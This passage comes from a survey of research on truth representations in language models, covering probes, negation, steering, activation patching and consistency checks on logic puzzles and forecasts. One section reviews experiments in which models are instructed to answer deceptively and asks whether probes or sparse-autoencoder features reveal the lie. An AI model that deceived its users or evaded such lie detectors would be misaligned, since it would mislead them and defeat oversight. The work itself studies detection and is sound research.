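In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe for plain statements (F0) is almost perfect on new plain statements from layer 4 onward. In layers 4 to 10, however, the same probe has an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. It consistently marks "Paris is not in Australia" as false and "Paris is not in France" as true. By the middle layers it works well on both plain and negated statements. A researcher who tested only plain statements might therefore pick a layer where the probe gets negated statements backwards.

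The two directions account for this. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G only about 10%, so by the algebra above the probe should be inverted. At layer 12, they explain about 33% each. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share is falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property. An early layer seems to represent the association between Paris and France, and later layers incorporate the "not".

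Bao and colleagues attributed the probes' failure on negation to the models' limited capability. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They chose one layer per model by comparing the distance between the true and false groups with the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this gave layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so some of the failures might have disappeared a few layers later. The choice of layer probably can't explain all of the failures, because in Llama-2-7B the groups barely separated at any layer, except for the statements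 about Spanish words. Model capability can't fully explain them either, because the larger Llama 2 model did worse in the results Garg cites for plain and negated statements about cities.

### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues found clear limits for statements that took several steps to check. Probes for F0 to F3 became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers. A model can solve F3, which appears to require counting, by checking whether both cities are in France. The F3 results resemble those for two facts joined by "and".

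With five cities, this shortcut no longer works. At layer 25, a probe trained on F4 reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on F3 reached only 0.57 on the same statements. The activations therefore contained some information about the truth of F4 statements, but mostly not along the direction that worked for F3. When the researchers varied the length of the list, most of the drop appeared once the list reached three cities.

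In arithmetic, truth became readable later in the network. At layer 25, a probe could separate correct from incorrect sums with one operation. With two or three operations, correct and incorrect sums overlapped heavily, and a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The incorrect answers were off by 1 to 10, so a rough estimate would often not have been enough to tell that they were wrong.

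The limit on harder tasks appeared in all four models, and may reflect what these models can work out in one pass more than how they represent truth. Vompa and Tammet found that open models with about 30 billion parameters did poorly at multi-step deduction unless they could write out their steps. Similarly, a model that has just read "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" may not have worked out the answer by the period, in which case a probe would have nothing to find.

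Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer these questions correctly, so we can't tell from their results whether the models lacked the knowledge or the truth direction failed. Harder statements were also longer, and the probes used activations from only the final position. The probes would have missed information that was spread over several positions or that a weighted sum can't extract.

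These are also small models by current standards, and none is a reasoning model. Of the models used to test how truth directions handle logic, Llama-3.1-70B is the closest in scale to frontier systems. Developers of leading closed models don't give outsiders access to activations, so it is unclear whether those models have the same limits.

### When the prompt asks for a verdict

In these experiments the model reads a statement on its own. Poulis and colleagues also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction under this prompt was almost at right angles to the original one. Probes trained without the prompt lost much of their accuracy on F0 and F1 at some layers, and did consistently worse on F3 to F5. The arithmetic probes lost less accuracy.

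Adding a question that asked for a verdict made some probes more general. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums scored 0.96 on average on the factual tasks F0 to F2 without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to the same tasks without the question but scored 0.96 with it. The arithmetic probes classified facts about cities this well even though the two tasks have almost no words in common. In the Gemma models, the improvement was greater for probes trained on counting.

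Differently worded questions gave similar directions, even when one asked for "True/False" and another for "Yes/No". Random words in place of the question changed the direction less than a real question did and did not bring the same improvement in transfer. When the prompt included the question but not "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the original.

The probe may be detecting which verdict the model is about to give after "Answer:". Such a probe would transfer well between tasks, since every task would end in a yes or a no. But it could not catch the model's false answers, because its output would match them. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes' outputs with the models' answers, so their experiments don't test this explanation.

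### "And" and "or"

Herrmann and Levinstein want a belief-like state to work across other logical combinations as well as negation. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, both plain and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes did better than chance on both kinds of pair. For statements about animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations, they did noticeably worse on "or" than on "and". The researchers take this as a sign that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

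Success here is weaker evidence of logic than it seems. Imagine a probe that merely counts how many halves of a sentence are true. Its scores would be:

| Halves | Count | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | true | true |
| One true | 1 | false | true |
| Neither true | 0 | false | false |

Suppose a probe scores a two-part sentence by counting its true parts and ignores the connecting word. For "and", every true sentence scores 2 and every false one scores less. For "or", every true sentence scores at least 1 and every false one scores 0. The probe would therefore have a perfect AUROC on each kind of sentence. A researcher could expose this flaw by requiring one fixed cutoff for both kinds, since a score of 1 would have to count as false for "and" and true for "or". The same applies to the good scores that Poulis and colleagues report on F2.

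Bao and colleagues also tested these probes on a task closer to ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55.3% of its answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. That makes it a useful filter, given that it was trained only on simple statements, but it missed most of the wrong answers.

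### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two outcomes must classify every sentence as true or false, even "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", in which both places are invented. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) studied such sentences in sixteen open models. It compared invented names that could not have appeared in the models' training data with places and things from well-known fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob SquarePants.

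Researchers first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they moved one kind of extra sentence into the "true" group, retrained the probe on the same model activations, and counted how many of its classifications changed.

| Topic | Verdicts changed: invented names | Verdicts changed: fiction |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Medical uses | 12.2% | 1.3% |
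| Word definitions | 40.6% | 8.2% |

For word definitions, most of these changes involved true statements that the second probe no longer classified as true. Dies and colleagues interpret the changes as weaknesses in how the models represent truth, and suggest that familiarity keeps the representation stable.

Part of the shift would be expected with any classifier, since the second probe had to learn a different category. The definitions dataset also had about 3,500 sentences with invented words and only about 2,500 true ones, so the new "true" group was mostly nonsense. But the number of relabeled sentences alone can't explain the result, because relabeling about 2,400 fictional definitions changed far fewer verdicts.

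The distances between groups of sentences in the activations may be a better explanation. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented names and 2.28 for fiction. A probe can put a distant group on the true side without moving its boundary much elsewhere. Sentences about invented places lie close to both the true and the false statements, so a boundary that puts them on the true side is likely to misclassify some real facts.

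## Whether models use the truth they represent

A state meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use only if it affects what the model writes. A probe alone cannot show this effect. Researchers use three kinds of intervention to study the step from activations to an answer, which they call the readout.

### Steering, patching and stitching

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction w to the activations:

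h′ = h + α·w

If w is a truth direction and α is positive, adding αw to a statement's activation moves it toward the true side. Marks and Tegmark did this with false statements and made a model more likely to call them true. But a large enough change in any direction can disturb a model, so careful researchers also test random vectors of the same length.

In activation patching, a researcher runs a donor model, saves its activations at one layer, and copies some of them into the same places in a recipient model. The donor and recipient can be the same model reading two prompts, or two versions of a model reading the same prompt. If the recipient then answers as the donor did, the copied activations were enough to produce the difference between their original answers.

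Stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. A base model and its post-trained version can often be joined directly, because the post-trained version started from the base model's parameters and its activations still have a similar structure.

What patching tests depends on which positions are patched. If a prompt asks whether a statement is true, gives the statement and ends with "Answer:", the model produces its answer at the last position, and attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. Patching only the statement tests whether a difference in answers comes from how the model represents the statement, while patching the words after it tests what information has reached those positions by the patched layer.

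### Answers that ignore "not"

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models judged 748 pairs of negated statements, each pair with one true and one false member, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock measured how strongly a model preferred "True" to "False" as its answer, and how well this preference ranked the true statements above the false ones. He reports the AUROC of that ranking as a sensitivity,

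d′ = √2 · z(AUROC)

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Chance is 0, a negative value means that the ranking is inverted, and 4.54 is the highest value that 748 pairs allow. A model that leans toward "False" on every statement can still get a high d′ if it leans less when the statement is true.

Probes trained on the negated statements scored 4.54 in every base model and at least 4.31 after post-training. The models' own answers were very different:

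| Model | Answers of the base model (d′) | Answers after post-training (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

OLMo 2's AUROC rose from about 0.71 to 0.99, and Apertus's from 0.27 to nearly 1. Supervised fine-tuning produced the entire improvement in both models, whose developers released the intermediate versions. The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable because those models gave less than a third of their probability to the two answer words.

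The probe scores also fit a simpler explanation than Laubrock's conclusion that the base models had already combined each fact with its negation. Every statement in this set contains "not", so a probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the city is in the country and reversing the label. Probes trained on plain statements support this explanation, because they got the negated ones backward in both base models (−1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus) and the right way round in the fine-tuned models (+0.69 and +3.05). The base models may therefore have represented which cities are in which countries, without a usable representation of whether the negated statements were true. Training one probe on plain and negated statements together would have been a better test.

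On a more varied set of plain facts, post-training had much less to correct. The base OLMo 2 model's answers scored 1.79 and a probe scored 2.15, or about 0.90 and 0.94 as AUROC. Post-training raised the answers' score only to 1.84. Accuracy on facts like these seems to be limited mostly by the information the model has learned.

### Where the repair lies

Laubrock stitched the lower layers of each base model to the upper layers of its fine-tuned version, and tested the results on 300 of the pairs. OLMo 2 and Apertus both have 32 layers:

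| Lower layers taken from the base model | OLMo 2 (d′) | Apertus (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| 8 | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| 16 | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| All | 0.63 | −0.87 |

Replacing the first eight layers with the base model's did no harm, but replacing the first 16 removed the repair. The parameters that matter most are therefore in layers 9 to 16. Stitching locates them only roughly, because a stitched model can behave unlike either of the models it combines, as OLMo 2 did when it scored 3.76.

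Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's layer 16 activations into the base model, but only at the words after the statement, which told the model to answer with one word. Patching these positions alone completely repaired both models, raising OLMo 2 from 0.63 to 3.26 and Apertus from −0.87 to 4.15.

The two models differed in the layers below. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, even though every later layer belonged to the base model. Fine-tuning had changed how the model represented a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. This also happened when the statement came before the question, so the change did not depend on the model processing the question first. In Apertus, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23%, while the activations of the words after it transferred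 96% by layer 10. Laubrock's title, "represented but misread", therefore fits Apertus better than OLMo 2.

### Training can also spoil a readout

Laubrock also asked the models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes separated the two groups well, but so did simple classifiers based on word frequencies. The models' answers were often near or below chance, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average.

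The training data may be the reason. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock found no request to judge who wrote a text. To test whether such examples matter, he fine-tuned the base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labeled judgments of news articles. On new articles, the model's answers scored 4.28 with the added judgments and −0.30 without them.

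But on short chat messages, the model with the extra examples scored −0.58. The features that indicate AI authorship in news tend to indicate the opposite in chats, and the model's answers still followed them. A probe could still detect the authorship of the chats about as well as before. Something similar could happen with truth if developers trained a model only on easily checked claims and its answers came to depend on a feature that matches truth only for those claims.

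### Whether one judgment affects the next

To reason, a model must use the truth of one statement when it judges another. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models premises followed by a hypothesis. For example, the premises might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter. The hypothesis then answers the question of when New York has its shortest day, either with "December", which the premises support, or with "June", which they contradict.

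The researchers trained probes on hypotheses without premises and then added the premises. In Llama 2 7B, one such probe gave supported hypotheses an average probability of 0.78 and contradicted ones 0.24, compared with 0.50 without premises, so its truth direction responded to context in the right way. But it also responded to context that should have made no difference. Random characters or irrelevant sentences, used in place of the premises, changed the probe's output by about as much, on average, as the real premises did. Training the probes with premises present roughly halved this error.

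To test whether the truth direction plays a part in the inference, the researchers shifted the premises' representations toward the false side of that direction at layers 8 to 14 of Llama 2 13B, then used a probe to measure the hypothesis along the same direction. Supported hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as expected if the model used the premises' position along that direction. The largest change was about ten percentage points. Because the outcome was a probe's reading, the result shows that one internal state affects another, but not that the model's answers would change.

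Schouten and colleagues also labeled some premises "incorrect" in the prompt. The instruction-tuned version of the model OLMo responded more to this label than the base version did. The researchers interpret this as a greater tendency to accept what the prompt asserts, even when it contradicts the model's own assessment. This tendency helps a model follow an argument, but it also means a false premise can move the truth reading as a true one would.

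### Logical validity

Models can misjudge whether a conclusion follows from its premises even when their activations contain the correct answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B on yes-or-no questions about short chains of relations, such as which object is in front of which. The model answered "yes" almost every time, but probes could recover the correct answer from its activations with an AUROC of up to 1.00.

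For "in front of" and "behind", the paper estimates a general preference for "yes" of 1.58 and a signal from the individual question of 0.63. If the two add, the model's score for "yes" is 2.21 when "yes" is correct and 0.95 when "no" is correct. Both scores are positive, so the model answers "yes" either way. A higher threshold for answering "yes" would fix this error, but not the inverted ranking in Apertus. When a model had answered two equivalent questions differently, patching late layers often restored the original answer. This also suggests a problem in the readout, though the paper does not rule out earlier errors.

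In other cases, the internal representation is itself wrong. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) studied how reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, judge whether worked solutions are valid. A probe trained on cases the models judged correctly was 89% accurate on new cases of that kind, but it did worse than chance on flawed solutions that had fooled the models. Training it on such solutions too raised its accuracy on them only to about chance. As the models reasoned, the probe's estimated probability that a flawed solution was valid rose from about 0.5 to more than 0.8. An engineer could not have caught these mistakes by comparing the models' answers with the probe's, because both were wrong.

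Some of these errors occur because models confuse validity with plausibility. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, but its conclusion is false. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that the directions for the two properties are closely aligned. Steering along the plausibility direction changed the models' judgments of validity, and steering along the validity direction changed their judgments of plausibility. The bias was larger in models whose two directions were more closely aligned. Vectors designed to separate the properties reduced the bias and made the answers more accurate, which is stronger evidence that models use these representations than a change in a probe's reading would be.

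Writing out the reasoning also helped. The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were right about 81% to 91% of the time without it, and all ten models in the study were right more than 89% of the time with it.

### Probes that detect the format of a task

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deduction, generalization from examples, and inference to the best explanation. The probes were 100% accurate at layer 32 of 40. But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, with its own vocabulary and layout, so a probe that only distinguished the benchmarks would have scored just as well.

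Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probes' accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. Because the benchmark and the kind of reasoning matched perfectly, removing one also removed the other. The accuracy would therefore have fallen even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning, so the drop does not show that format alone explained the probes' earlier accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that their correction may have removed real signal.

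Their steering test avoids this problem but used at most 15 questions, all of which the model had got wrong. Steering from one kind of reasoning toward another corrected 40.0% of them, compared with 31.7% for random directions, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the model represents kinds of reasoning, but it shows that even a probe with perfect accuracy can prove little when the groups it separates come from different sources.

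Truth probes are less prone to this problem when the true and false statements share a template, as in Marks and Tegmark's data. But a researcher who took true statements from an encyclopedia and false ones from a collection of rumors would have the same difficulty as Sahoo and colleagues.

Even a probe that reads the right property may not find a direction that controls the answer. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) examined Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight points in training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly by step 1,000 at every size, yet steering along the same direction had no meaningful effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step. The information reached the models' outputs much more slowly. The models may still have used it along a different direction from the one the probe found.

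### Instructions to lie

If a model's activations still separate true from false when it lies, an engineer might detect the lie. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether statements were true. They told the models to be honest, told them to be deceptive and answer incorrectly, or did not mention honesty. On plain statements, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 97% under the honest prompt to 10% under the deceptive one, but Mistral-7B still scored 92% under the deceptive prompt.

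Under all three prompts, probes on Llama and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct could predict whether the required answer was "True" or "False". The researchers conclude that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. The probes can't establish this, because the researchers trained a separate one for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe could succeed by reading either one. A better test would train a probe under the honest prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. The probe would be following the truth if it still marked true statements as true, and the planned answer if it reversed its labels.

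Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation vector with only a few of thousands of possible features. In Llama, the deceptive prompt changed these features much more than switching from a neutral to an honest prompt did, and the change was largest between about layers 10 and 16. A few features were active almost only under one instruction. Such features might help detect that a model has been told to lie, but the researchers did not intervene on them, so it is unclear whether they help produce the false answer. A model that deceives without being told to might not activate them.

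### Ranking solutions by their activations

An engineer can use information in a model's activations even if the model does not. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) does this to rank a model's candidate solutions to mathematics problems. The usual method is to have a second model reread each solution, which takes a lot of computation. *HSRM* instead saves the activations that the first model computed at the end of each reasoning step, and a small transformer with about 2 million parameters uses them to rank the solutions. The transformer learns from the first model's attempts, labeled only by whether they reached the correct final answer, so nobody has to grade the individual steps.

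Li and Zhu tested it on four mathematical benchmarks, in 16 combinations of benchmark and solution-writing model. In 15 of them, it matched or beat a verifier with 55 million parameters that read only the text. That makes it an efficient replacement for a small verifier, but the comparison does not show how it would do against a large one. It can only choose among the solutions it receives, so it cannot help when all are wrong. Its training labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning would count as correct.

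## Whether answers stay consistent when the question changes form

Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, but anyone who can ask a model questions can check whether its answers agree with each other. Burns and colleagues looked for this kind of agreement in activations.

### Scoring answers without an answer key

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that it will rain in Boston tomorrow and 0.7 that it won't. These probabilities are inconsistent whatever the weather does, because they should sum to 1. A bettor could use them as prices and sell the model a $0.50 ticket that pays $1 if it rains and a $0.70 ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 either way. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book.

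The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using such bets to score language models. His method relies on a theorem by Bruno de Finetti from 1937, which states that a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. The score is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee:

L(p) = max over stakes b of min over outcomes ω of Σᵢ bᵢ(1ᵢ(ω) − p(Eᵢ)), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

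Here p(Eᵢ) is the model's probability for event Eᵢ, and 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. In the Boston example, the score is 0.1 per dollar staked. The question writer needs to know how the events are logically related, but not which will happen. If the score is zero, no other test of the same answers could show that they are incoherent. Andrews stresses that a coherent model's beliefs could still be terrible.

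When only the wording changes, a simpler measure is enough. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, compares the model's probabilities for the next token after a text x and after a logically equivalent rewording t(x):

TV(p(· | x), p(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a model gives "true", "false" and "uncertain" probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 before the rewording and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 after it, the distance is 0.20. A model is invariant to within ε if no rewording of the chosen kind produces a distance greater than ε. Højer also defines a matching measure for inference, in which a conclusion y that follows from x by some rule should have a probability of at least 1 − δ.

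Højer did not measure any model this way. The next token gives little information about models that write out their reasoning first, so experimenters usually compare final answers. A model that answered "true" to everything would have an ε of zero.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect text predictors to fail such tests. It describes a training corpus in which half the authors assert a claim and half deny it, but 70% of the formal texts come from those who assert it and 70% of the informal texts from those who deny it. A perfect predictor would then give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. Someone who bought a bet on the claim at 0.3 and sold it at 0.7 would gain 0.4 whether or not the claim was true. More data or a larger model would only reproduce this gap more exactly.

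Dragonevskiy agrees that the predictor is right to treat style as evidence about the author, but argues that a user's choice of wording is no evidence about whether the claim is true. The proof covers only text prediction, so post-training could narrow the gap.

### Rewording logic problems

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, tested models on puzzles whose rules a program can rewrite. In a simplified version of one puzzle, Aurora studies cinema, and a rule states that if she studies cinema or watches classics, she appreciates film history. The model has to decide whether "Aurora appreciates film history" is true, false or uncertain. The researchers kept the facts and the question the same and rewrote the rules with three laws of logic:

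| Law | Equivalence | The rule after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Material implication | "if p then q" is "not p, or q" | It is not the case that Aurora studies cinema or watches classics, or she appreciates film history. |
| Double negation | "p" is "not not p" | If it is not the case that Aurora fails to study cinema or watch classics, she appreciates film history. |
| De Morgan | "p or q" is "not (not p and not q)" | If Aurora does not both fail to study cinema and fail to watch classics, she appreciates film history. |

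In a mixed version, each step of the reasoning used one of the laws, picked at random. The models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B, all from 2025, so newer models may do better. Between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers changed from the original to the mixed version, about 20 percentage points more than when the original puzzles were run again. Explaining the laws in the prompt barely helped, raising Gemini's accuracy on the mixed version from 67.7% to 70.4% and lowering Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%.

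Some of the changes must come from harder wording, because accuracy fell by up to 20 points on the mixed version. Liu and colleagues therefore compared rewritten versions with each other. Between the mixed version and the one that used only material implication, Qwen's answers differed on 19.2% of puzzles, compared with 2.6% when it was given the same puzzles twice. In the same comparison of versions, 12.5% of o3's answers changed from right to wrong and 10.8% from wrong to right. If the only difference were that one version was harder, most changes would have gone in one direction.

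This is good evidence that the form of a rule matters in itself, with two reservations. The researchers measured run-to-run noise only on the original wording, and models' answers may vary more on convoluted sentences. The material implication sentences are also ambiguous in English, because "It is not the case that" could apply to the whole sentence, which would mean that Aurora does none of the three things. A model that interprets the sentence this way gets the intended meaning wrong but may still reason correctly.

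### A diagram that is the same for every wording

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, called LoGIST, gives the model a representation of the puzzle that doesn't depend on wording. It uses a decision diagram, which evaluates a formula by checking its variables one at a time in a fixed order. For (x₁ or x₂) and x₃, the diagram has three nodes:

| Node | If the variable is false | If the variable is true |
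|---|---|---|
| x₁ (start) | go to x₂ | go to x₃ |
| x₂ | the formula is false | go to x₃ |
| x₃ | the formula is false | the formula is true |

A full tree of checks would have seven nodes, one for x₁, two for x₂ and four for x₃. The program shrinks the tree by deleting any node whose branches both lead to the same place and by merging identical parts. For example, once x₁ is true, x₂ no longer matters, so the program deletes that copy of x₂.

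If the order of variables is fixed, all equivalent formulas over the same variables have the same diagram. For example, rewriting the formula as "(x₁ and x₃) or (x₂ and x₃)", or replacing "x₁ or x₂" with "not (not x₁ and not x₂)", leaves the three nodes unchanged.

LoGIST builds one diagram for all of a puzzle's facts and rules, and a small neural network turns the diagram into a vector. The researchers train this network to give similar vectors to diagrams of the same shape and dissimilar vectors to diagrams of different shapes. At every eighth layer, an extra attention step gives the language model access to the vector, and a learned gate controls how much the step adds. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with and without LoGIST, using only puzzles with ordinary if-then rules. They tried supervised fine-tuning and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, which rewarded correct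 final answers.

| Training method | Answers changed: without LoGIST | Answers changed: with | Accuracy on mixed version: without | Accuracy on mixed version: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 19.0% | 15.8% | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.9% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| GRPO | 37.1% | 16.6% | 62.7% | 66.8% |

With reinforcement learning, LoGIST more than halved the share of answers that changed but raised accuracy by only two to four points. On the original wording, the PPO model's accuracy was 71.0% without LoGIST and 70.8% with it. On FOLIO, a set of human-written logic problems, LoGIST raised the GRPO model's accuracy from 62.1% to 65.0%.

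The method needs the puzzle in formal logic as well as in words. When Llama translated the mixed version, 73.6% of its translations had the right structure. Accuracy was then 65.6%, close to the 66.8% achieved with perfect translations. A user therefore doesn't have to supply the formulas, at least for puzzles as regular as these.

A more basic problem is that the diagram already contains the answer. The program puts the statement in question first in the order of variables. In the paper's diagram for a longer puzzle about Aurora, the first node represents whether she contributes to film preservation, and its "false" branch leads straight to "the formula is false". The premises cannot all be true if she does not contribute, so they entail that she does. A few lines of code could read this answer from the diagram, whereas the models with LoGIST are right about two-thirds of the time. Some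 of their gain may also come from the vector passing on part of the answer rather than from better reasoning. Writing the diagram out as text in the prompt did not have the same benefit. After supervised training, it left accuracy on the mixed version almost unchanged and raised the share of changed answers from 19.0% to 21.3%.

### Checking forecasts

Consistency checks are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody has the answer key yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten checks, including these:

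- Negation: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Consequence: if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B).

They also score a violation by the profit that a bettor could guarantee, but with a market rule that penalizes mistakes more heavily near 0 and 1. If a forecaster gives a statement a probability of p and its negation q, the score is

V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

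Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a violation of 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057. Both sums are 0.1 away from 1, but the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to a bettor than the difference between 50% and 60%.

The researchers ran models from 2024 on questions that had since resolved, so they could compare violations with the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. Models that violated the conditional check more also forecast worse, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. They might be lower because a forecaster can pass the negation check by answering 50% to everything, which fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters and that better models tend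 to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

Researchers tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini a question along with its negation or a paraphrase, then adjusted the probabilities until they were consistent with each other. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check the program had used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

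### The law of total probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on a harder requirement. A model might estimate the chance of X directly, or consider each possible explanation z and average over them:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X given z)

By this law of total probability, both routes must give the same number. Scientist AI is a proposed design that would average over explanations in this way, and its training objective penalizes disagreement between the two routes. Potash examined how consistent models are without such training.

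In one of his items, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives each source's track record and states how often careful and careless sources are right. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The correct values are:

- The plant will close: 0.307.
- A newspaper called the Gazette is careful: 0.258.
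- The plant will close, given that the Gazette is careful: 0.114.
- The plant will close, given that it is careless: 0.374.

These numbers are consistent, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. In other items, models had to diagnose a faulty pump or judge a claim that combined several smaller claims. Some versions replaced the numbers with words such as "usually".

Potash measures disagreement as a residual in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). If a model answers 0.6 directly and its other answers combine to 0.5, the residual is log(0.6/0.4) − log(0.5/0.5) = 0.41.

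Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate two causes of disagreement. If the residuals are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, the model's answers depend on the wording but show no lasting conflict. If they are 0.3 each time, the conflict persists. He estimates the persistent part as

persistent² = average of r̄² − σ²/3

where r̄ is the mean residual over the three wordings and σ² is the variance due to wording. The last term removes the noise that remains after averaging three values.

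| Model | Mean size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent incoherence | Error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

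The two most coherent models' direct answers differed from their combined answers by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual, but GLM's comes mostly from wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it, while much of Gemini's would remain. The estimates of persistent incoherence are based on only 83 cases, and they are clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but not for the other three models.

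All seven models were nearly perfect when the news and pump items gave every number. The largest residuals came from combined claims described in words, where Haiku's averaged 0.80 and Gemini's 0.64. More reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, the longer reasoning was no more coherent.

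Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Gemini's direct answers had an average error of 0.41 in log-odds when the residual was at most 0.1, and 1.68 when it was above 0.5. This relationship is partly arithmetic, because two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Users can still find doubtful answers by looking for large residuals, without knowing the correct answers.

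The residual doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong. When the residual was large, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. DeepSeek's direct answer was wrong when Potash asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if it were charged slowly, regardless of which production line it came from. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, and those came disproportionately from one line. Its answers about each line separately were all correct and combined to the right answer, 0.605.

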